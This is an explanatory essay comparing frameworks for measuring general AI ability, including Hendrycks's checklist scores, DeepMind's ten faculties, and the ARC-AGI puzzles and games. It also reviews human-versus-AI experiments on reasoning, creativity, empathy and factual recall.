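Hendrycks and colleagues describe each ability on the checklist, give sample questions and sometimes point to an existing benchmark. A person then judges whether the system can do the task. They usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient, partly because companies sometimes train models on material very like the test, and they recommend rewording the questions to guard against this. Developers will find it harder to train a model for the checklist because it has no fixed set of questions. However, Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals, so a score of 57% depends partly on who is grading.

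The scores within each domain are more uneven than the totals. GPT-5 earned every point for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half the points for induction, and none for adaptation. The adaptation test requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 also earned full marks for recognizing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgment. Both models got 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

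A model can score zero here and still have some of the ability. GPT-4 scored 0 for on-the-spot reasoning but full marks for arithmetic, which includes word problems, so it could evidently reason a little, though not well enough to earn a point. The zeros for long-term storage probably reflect something closer to a complete absence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this gap "amnesia", because the model has to take in the context again in every interaction, and they consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

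All these scores date from 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists none for later models. Some are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues expected to hold back AI agents that use computers, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well on a test of computer use. They also thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Someone would have to grade the newer models to find out how close any of them came.

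### Averaging a profile that contains a zero

The total of 57% is an ordinary average, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean is less forgiving. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

If any score is zero, the product is zero, and so is the result. The two methods therefore give very different pictures of GPT-5.

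| GPT-5's profile | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As graded, with 0 for storage | 57% | 0% |
| Storage raised to 1 | 58% | 49% |
| Storage raised to 3 | 60% | 54% |
| Storage still 0, everything else perfect | 90% | 0% |

A first point for storage raises the average no more than a first point for anything else, but it raises the geometric mean more than every other possible improvement put together. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem with their average, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0 for storage, which they say would be severely limited in practice. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

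Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a score between these two extremes. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls toward 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and below 0, weak scores lower it even more. Fourati averages the results for values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%. He justifies the stricter measure by arguing that abilities depend on each other. In people, for example, a poor working memory limits reasoning, and a complex machine often performs only as well as its weakest part.

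The argument is reasonable, but the 24% figure is fairly arbitrary. Negative values of $p$ don't work with a score of zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, and so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0. With one billionth, it would have been about 8%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. That is weak support, because the designers could have lowered those scores by making the puzzles harder.

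Strict scores also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applied an unweighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score fell from 70% to about 5%, entirely because of a zero for adaptation, which is worth one point in a hundred. With enough subdivisions, almost any system and many people would have a zero somewhere. An adult born deaf who communicates by signing would score 0 for auditory processing and therefore 0 overall by the geometric mean, though nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence.

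Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the job. A system without lasting memory can answer a single question about tax law but will struggle to keep a firm's accounts for a year. No formula for combining ten scores can be right for both jobs, which is a good reason to prefer a profile of separate scores to a single total.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped the single score in March 2026. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). It also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition.

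Social cognition is a composite because dealing with people uses several of the basic faculties at once. A nurse giving a family bad news has to read their faces, remember what they already know, work out what they fear, and hold back hurtful remarks. A system might pass a separate test of each ability and still be unable to combine them.

Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a single faculty because their framework is meant to locate weaknesses, and a weakness in learning can look like a weakness in memory. They explain that a system has failed to learn if it recalls its old knowledge but can't update it, and has failed to remember if it learns something and later loses it. They list six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others, by practice, and from rewards and punishments. Unlike Chollet, they do not treat learning as the essence of intelligence.

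Learning is one of ten faculties in this framework, but it counts for more than a tenth. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, so a system that can't learn is not an AGI, however good it is at everything else. In Hendrycks and colleagues' average, by contrast, a complete lack of storage lowers the score by ten points.

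To produce a profile, testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and be kept secret so that no developer can train on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would report what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

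Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals for lacking robust comparisons with people. This criticism is fair for the 2025 scores, because graders applied a "well-educated adult" standard instead of comparing the systems with people who had taken the test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Very few adults would reach 100%, since it requires knowledge of calculus and art history as well as a good sense of rhythm.

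Percentiles can mislead too. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile that is above the human median on all ten faculties. If people's scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, about the usual figure for human mental tests, only one person in eleven has such a profile. Burnell and colleagues write that a system with this profile can match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half differs from one faculty to another. A system just above the median on every faculty would beat only about one person in eleven on all ten.

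Burnell and colleagues profiled imaginary systems in their paper. They judged that existing benchmarks were not good enough to profile real ones, because the benchmarks had large gaps in their coverage of several faculties and many of the good tests were already public.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues invited the public to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran from March 17 to April 16, 2026, on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. It offered ten prizes of $10,000, two for each faculty, and four grand prizes of $25,000.

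Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. The blogger zxsimon, who designed it with a partner, described it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In half of the games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, but added "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

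The other half are simplified Pokémon battles in which the player has to discover which creature beats which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but kept trying alternatives until about turn 13, when the rules reversed. zxsimon attributes this partly to poor working memory. But the model received the record of earlier turns each time it moved, so another possible explanation is that it gave that record too little weight. Five people tried the games and found them easy, which suggests that the models' mistakes are real weaknesses, but the group was far from the representative sample that DeepMind wants.

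Information about the other winners is limited. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the software tools site nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI had obviously written another winning entry. The piece doesn't name that entry or examine its quality, and a test could be sound even if its description is badly written.

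Burnell and colleagues warn that a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, which makes any profile uncertain. DeepMind has since launched a benchmark of 544 prompts to test reliability, which Kelly (2026) announced in November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time and not just once. Human tests rarely need to repeat a question, because a person who can name the capital of France today can almost certainly do so tomorrow.

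### Logic, creativity, empathy and recall in the two frameworks

The two frameworks test many of the same things but give them very different importance.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Deduction and induction, 6 points | Reasoning, a faculty of its own |
| Creativity | Fluency in producing ideas, words and sketches, part of a 6-point test | No faculty, but tests of flexible thinking, knowledge and problem solving |
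| Empathy | Theory of mind, 2 points, and parts of general knowledge and vision | Social cognition, a composite faculty |
| Recall | Storage and retrieval, 20 points, with another 10 for working memory | Memory, a faculty separate from learning |

The two frameworks differ most in how they treat empathy. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains, counting an understanding of other people's feelings as common sense and the recognition of emotion in a face as part of describing images. A system with no grasp of other people could lose only a few points and still score over 90%. In DeepMind's framework, the same system would fall below the human median on social cognition, which would be enough to show it lacked human generality.

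Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out partly because quality is hard to judge. They also mention an argument that being new and good is a feature of intelligent behavior in general. If so, a separate score for creativity would count the same ability twice. But without that score, a system could do well on all the ingredients and still never have a good idea, and its profile would not show this.

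Burnell and colleagues include in recall the ability to remember to do something later, such as buying milk on the next trip to the store, and the ability to forget information that is wrong or out of date. An assistant that keeps every note it has made would do badly on the second.

### What a human test measures in a machine

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated in known ways. A child who can't fill in the missing letter in "do_r" probably can't write a clear paragraph either. GPT-4 scored zero on missing letters but got full marks for writing. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can have trouble with spelling even when they understand the text. GPT-4's score on missing letters therefore mostly reflected how software had divided the words, rather than the literacy that the question measures in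 a child.

The same problem can make a model look better than it is. Remembering a short list is hard for people because they have to hold it in mind, but a model that receives the list as text has it in its context the whole time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text. Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-5 handled long contexts better, but they counted that improvement under reading.

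Hendrycks and colleagues answer this objection mainly by testing many narrow abilities, so that a strength in one doesn't mask a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each faculty, and they treat a test that fails to isolate its faculty as a source of uncertainty. Both measures reduce the effect of a single test's quirks, but they don't establish that a machine's score predicts anything else it will do. zxsimon points out that decades of research link people's test results to success at work, but little such research exists for language models. zxsimon concedes that Turn Bench has no such evidence either. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that researchers still have to demonstrate the link between their faculties and practical tasks, and that nobody should deploy a system without testing it on the actual work.

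Until that evidence exists, these tests are most informative when the task matters in itself. An assistant that can't recall yesterday's conversation is a problem for its users, whatever the cause. But a high score for sorting nonsense words is very weak evidence that a model is useful.

The two groups also disagree about how to treat aids such as web search. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as putting huge amounts of text in the context to make up for missing long-term memory, or searching the web to make up for unreliable recall. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient, break down over weeks of work and create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because its parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that a history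 question no longer tests memory if the system can search the web.

An assistant that saves notes about each day's work is a hard case for both approaches. It could pass many of Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tasks, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, even though they might well call the notes a contortion. Their checklist grades results, although their discussion is about how a system produces them. DeepMind's approach is more consistent, but it may credit the model with the work of the engineers who built the harness.

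Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with the objection that the weights are arbitrary. They chose equal weights to emphasize breadth and say that other choices could be reasonable. The choice makes a moderate difference. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three memory domains would lower it to 50%. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The weights within domains are harder to defend. For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, and understanding what other people believe is worth two.

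Hendrycks and colleagues left out bodily skill because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They still award points for reaction time, which fits badly with this aim because a model's reaction time depends heavily on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their list of faculties for that reason, though they still want testers to measure it. They include control of a body or a robot as a form of generation, but say little about touch. Leaving out the body hardly matters for work such as bookkeeping, but it means that a machine could score 100% on the 2025 checklist and still fail the coffee test.

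## Experiments comparing AI and people on reasoning, creativity, empathy and recall

Test batteries cover many abilities with a few questions each. Experiments on one ability can use much harder questions, and many compare AI with people. The significance of a result depends heavily on who those people are. "AI outperforms humans" could describe beating undergraduates at recognizing emotions or beating specialists at their own calculations, which are very different achievements.

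### Reasoning

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, to avoid questions that were already in models' training data. One problem is to find the typical width of the disturbances that form at a certain height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The solver has to set up a three-dimensional simulation, run it and measure the result. The answers are hard to guess, and Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answer.

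GPT-6 Astra worked without human hints but could search the web and run programs. It got 49 problems right, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and two models with downloadable weights got 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in all of those cases.

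No people took the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighboring specialties would take considerably longer. The estimate has some support, since one of them took about a day to adapt an earlier calculation to one of the problems. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra covers more of physics than any one person, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate than a specialist, because nobody knows how many problems specialists would get right in their own fields. Each system attempted the set only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 89%.

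Memory played a large part too. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems and Opus again solved 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. One uses notation that a person could not understand without looking up the paper it comes from. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. The test therefore measures reasoning and recall together, which is fine for judging a research assistant but makes it harder to tell how good the reasoning is by itself.

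Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they can be solved by extending known results with known techniques. A conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979 is not this kind of problem. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of it within hours of each other in late November 2026, as *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports.

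The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table with 20 rows, each has about 2.4 quintillion terms, but a shortcut makes the determinant quick to compute. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both companies' models proved the conjecture, and the proof-checking program Lean verified both proofs. The result doesn't settle the more famous P versus NP question, but many experts thought it would have to be proved first.

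The human comparison group here is everyone who worked on the problem for 47 years, which is a much higher standard than any exam. But a proof checked in Lean doesn't show how much of the reasoning people supplied, which varies widely. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude that same month, after months of guiding the model. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a comparison summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

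The physics problems and Valiant's conjecture were already formulated, but researchers usually also have to decide what to calculate and whether to believe the result. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills with 56 projects that 42 physicists had already carried out. The AI system received a brief like one a laboratory head might give at the start of a project. It then had ten hours to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. It passed only if its numbers were right and its paper met every requirement essential to the project's scientific validity.

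Astra passed 23% of its attempts, and Opus 5.5 did best with 27%. Opus got the numbers right in 46% of its attempts, but about two in five of those failed on the quality of the research. Physicists then read all 168 attempts Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting. Among the failures, 48% involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough and 34% involved poor physical intuition, while ignorance of physics was a much smaller problem. One typical mistake was circular checking, where Astra tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

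There is no fair human score for these projects either. The physicists' own papers, where they could supply them, averaged 96% under the same grading criteria, but the physicists had written many of those criteria. They also had far more time. The original projects took an average of about 270 days and roughly 140 hours of work each, based on a reported total of more than 8,000 hours.

Even so, the contrast between 98% and 23% is informative, because both results come from the same model in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex. Astra reasons extremely well once somebody has posed a precise question, but much less reliably when it has to choose its own methods and check its own conclusions. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression from using such systems. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist switches to a simpler one that is still interesting, and current systems seemed to them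 poor at this. They add that they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

### Creativity

Many experiments on creativity measure whether ideas are new but not whether they are good. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people. The main task was to name ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. A program scored each list by how seldom its words appear in similar contexts, so "cat, dog, horse" would score lower than "cat, treaty, magma". Some models, including GPT-4, beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth averaged higher still.

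These two findings are closer than they sound. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the upper half is at about the 79th percentile. A model that beats the average person but not the average of the upper half is then between the 50th and 79th percentiles, which is good but not exceptional. The task also doesn't measure the quality of ideas, since it only involves listing ten unrelated nouns.

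Blind ratings of stories come closer to measuring quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and leading chatbots to imitate 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the chatbots were given only instructions and examples, readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After ChatGPT was further trained on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages.

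This result counts against the belief that machines can't write good prose. But imitating an existing author is a limited kind of creativity, and the experiment can't show whether a model could have invented one of those styles. The human competitors were also graduates of writing programs, not the award-winning authors themselves.

Research ideas can be tested more strictly because someone can carry them out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. On average, the researchers placed the ideas they had submitted only slightly above the middle of their own past ideas, so the AI ideas were not compared with the researchers' best.

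In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas finished ahead on many measures. Evidently, the AI ideas had seemed more promising than they proved to be in practice. Experiments that only rate proposals, as most do, are therefore likely to overrate AI.

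A model can also repeat itself even when its individual ideas are good. When Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from a model, but that those stories resembled each other more than stories by writers who had worked alone.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found a much smaller loss of variety. They had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios for five existing tests, including one about a woman who misses a favorite coworker who has moved to another branch. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not close to any of the originals. Other people sorted the scenarios into piles by content, making an average of 6.4 piles for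 ChatGPT's scenarios and 6.9 for the originals.

The new tests were also as difficult as the originals on average, but some were much easier or much harder. People scored 93% on one of ChatGPT's tests, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on another, compared with 68% on the original. A test designer would have to fix both before using them.

All these experiments tested models that are now at least a year old, so the gap between AI and the best people may have narrowed. Mathematics now provides stronger evidence about the best work than any rating study. The proof of Valiant's conjecture is new, and Lean has confirmed that it is correct. Few other fields can check quality by computer. In physics, Chandra and colleagues observed that when they asked AI systems for new problems, the systems dwelt on details that a person might find uninteresting. This is also an impression, but it agrees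 with the finding that AI ideas lose more of their appeal than people's ideas do when someone tries them out.

### Empathy

Schlegel and colleagues also gave the original five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Some questions describe a situation and ask what the person is most likely to feel. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the choices include relief, regret and hope. Other questions ask for the best thing to do, such as when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people, and every model scored above the human average on every test.

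The human figure comes from samples that the tests' designers had used years earlier, made up mostly of students, with some university staff and paid online workers. Schlegel and colleagues' own volunteers, who took the original tests for comparison with ChatGPT's versions, averaged 62%. Two of those tests were shortened, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the models' real lead may be nearer 19 points than 25, which would still be large.

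The models might have memorized the answers, since the questions for three of the tests are available online. But they did just as well on a fourth test, about managing one's own feelings at work, whose questions copyright restricts. They scored 86% on it, compared with 56% for people. A more important limitation is that the questions are multiple-choice, with answers based on expert opinion or psychological theory. They test whether someone knows what a considerate person would do, which people can know without doing it.

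In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht had 556 people rate written replies to descriptions of personal experiences. The raters found the AI replies more compassionate than the human ones, even when trained crisis-line workers had written the human replies. They still rated the AI replies as more compassionate when they knew whether a person or an AI had written each one.

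*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read empathetic replies written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed the author was human. Even when replies were labeled as human, participants who suspected that AI had helped write them gave lower ratings.

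These two results are compatible because an AI label can lower the rating of an AI reply and still leave it above the typical human reply. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), people described their own situations and received a reply. The researchers varied both who wrote the reply and how it was labeled, which let them separate the two effects. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as AI.

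If the purpose of empathy is to help the person in distress, there is a strong case that a good reply counts as empathy even without any feeling behind it. Patients rarely ask whether a doctor who breaks bad news well also felt sad. Schlegel and colleagues point out that tiredness, mood and competing demands make people respond less well than they could, whereas a model can perform at its best in every conversation. They claim only that models show "cognitive empathy", meaning accurate reasoning about emotions, and say their results don't address whether AI can simulate feeling with someone.

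The counterargument is that a friend's reply also shows that somebody with other things to do chose to spend time on the person's trouble. A reply from a model that will answer anyone at any hour can't show that, however well written it is. Rubin and colleagues' results fit this view. Whether a reply was labelled as human or AI mattered most when it expressed shared feeling and care, and people who wanted emotional engagement tended to choose a human.

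Both views seem right, but about different needs. Someone who wants to know how to apologize to a sister mainly needs good advice, while a grieving person may mainly want company. The experiments support the claim that models can give good written advice. They leave out tone of voice and facial expression, and they usually cover one exchange with a stranger rather than months of support, when a helper has to notice changes and remember what helped last time.

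### Recall

A quiz score combines how many facts a model knows with what it does when it doesn't know one, though each matters separately. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) set out to measure both with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and still publishes results for new ones.

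A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed wrongly on 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly and declined the rest. This rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a model with a rate of 60% answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. It guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20 and declines 8, so about 13% of its answers are wrong. A model with Argon's rate that answers only 40 correctly would guess wrongly on about 2 of the other 60 and decline 58,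 so about 5% of its answers would be wrong. The second model's answers are more trustworthy, but it gives half as many correct ones.

A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier version of its rankings, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest share of correct answers in the later rankings, at 79%. That is a big change from November 2025, when all but three of the models that Artificial Analysis (2025) had tested were more likely to make up an answer to a difficult question than to get it right.

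Artificial Analysis attributes much of the guessing to tests that reward correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones. On such a test, a model scores higher by attempting every question, which also benefits the company training it. If a wrong answer instead loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. Outside of tests, how often a model should guess depends on the task. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might with the dose of a drug, the model should be more than 91% sure before answering. Guessing is useful in some other tasks. Artificial Analysis gives the example of writing new code, where a failed attempt may do little harm.

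Artificial Analysis compares models with each other, not with people. It has no human figure to set beside Argon's 4%, so it's unclear whether Argon guesses less often than a person would under the same rules. The questions cover too many topics for almost anyone to do well. Models have also solved physics problems without web search, which suggests that they store far more specialist knowledge than any individual. The questions test only knowledge already learned, not memory for new experience.

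### Separate tasks and combined work

| Ability | Main result | People in the comparison | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics calculations | None, only an estimate that an expert needs about a day or less for each | Choosing the question |
| Creativity | Some models beat the average person at naming unrelated words, but not the average of the more creative half | 100,000 people | Whether the ideas are any good |
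| Empathy | Six models averaged 81% on emotional intelligence tests, against 56% for people | Mostly students | Shared feeling and support over time |
| Recall | Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of those it didn't answer correctly | None | Memory for new experience |

Success on separate tasks doesn't show that the abilities work together, as they must when a nurse breaks bad news to a family. None of these experiments tests one system on a task that combines all four abilities, and the results in the table come from different models. Models can also rank differently on different abilities. Gemini 4 Argon is very good at declining to guess, but it passed only 8% of its research attempts in the study by You and colleagues, compared with 23% for GPT-6 Astra.

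Of the experiments here, those research projects come closest to testing abilities in combination, since they require recall of the literature, reasoning, some originality and clear writing. Astra's drop from 98% on calculations to 23% on whole projects suggests that combining abilities is much harder than using them one at a time. But the projects also required judgment about which questions and errors matter, and weakness in that judgment may explain the drop instead.

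## Tests of how quickly AI learns unfamiliar tasks

The physics calculations could not show how much of Astra's success came from reasoning and how much from knowing the literature. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid this problem. Their puzzles require almost no prior knowledge, so anyone who does well should have learned to solve them on the spot. The tests apply his definition of intelligence as how efficiently one acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and a yearly competition.

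### Grid puzzles

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format that the first two versions share. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, and each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose each "before" grid has several green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the "after" grids, the insides of the closed outlines have turned yellow and everything else is the same. The rule is to fill the closed outlines with yellow. If the closed outlines in the examples are also the largest, a test-taker might conclude that the rule is to fill large outlines. A new grid with a large open outline and a small closed one would expose the mistake.

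ARC-AGI puzzles require only what children know by about the age of four, such as what an object is, the difference between inside and outside, and small numbers. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one shouldn't help much with the next. Two people who tried the secret puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle, and people need about five minutes for each, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

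Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, Chollet wrote in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Models soon did well on ARC-AGI-2 too. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

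Some of this progress comes from practice on similar puzzles, though nobody knows how much. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found a less obvious sign of practice in Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the grids as numbers, but Gemini correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, even though its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the color code. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had done this deliberately or how much it had raised scores.

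A program can get a modest score on ARC-AGI-2 without a language model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that a program with no neural network solved 13.33% of the public puzzles by searching for short rules that fit the examples, at a cost of $0.000035 each. The third-placed entry in 2025 had a similar score, but on the secret puzzles.

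### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't assume that green means "go".

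Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers ran a program that pressed keys at random, and rejected levels that it solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a public game called FT09. Some of its tiles have small patterns that show which neighboring tiles must match a certain color and which must not. The player first has to realize that the patterns are instructions. This isn't easy for people either. Of the ten players whose results appear in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, four finished all six levels and two never got past the first.

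The examples in a grid puzzle contain all the evidence needed to solve it, whereas a player in a game has to find the evidence by acting and also choose a goal. Some models do well on the puzzles but poorly on the games. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which use puzzles, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games.

### The human baseline and the score

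The foundation tested members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Its publications give totals ranging from 458 to 486 people. Each participant tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each. Participants received at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not mean that a typical person can finish them all. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the secret games are harder.

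A model's score on a level depends on how many moves it makes. *Schema* (2026), a paper about software for playing the games, gives the formula in this form:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of moves the model makes, and $h$ is the median number among people who finished the level. If the median person needs 20 moves and the model needs 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 squared, or 25%. Without the squaring, the model would get 50%, which the foundation thought rewarded trial and error too much. The foundation stops a model after five times the human median, or 100 moves in this example, when finishing the level would score 4%.

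Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. If the model takes 40 moves on level 3 but matches people everywhere else, its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + (3 \times 0.25) + 4 + 5 + 6}{21} \approx 89\%$$

If an AI takes twice as many moves as people on every level, it scores 25%. The final score is the average over all the games.

An AI can earn up to 115% on a level it completes very efficiently, but no more than 100% on a game. Extra credit on one level can make up for a slow one, so a total of 100% doesn't necessarily mean, as the foundation says, that the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

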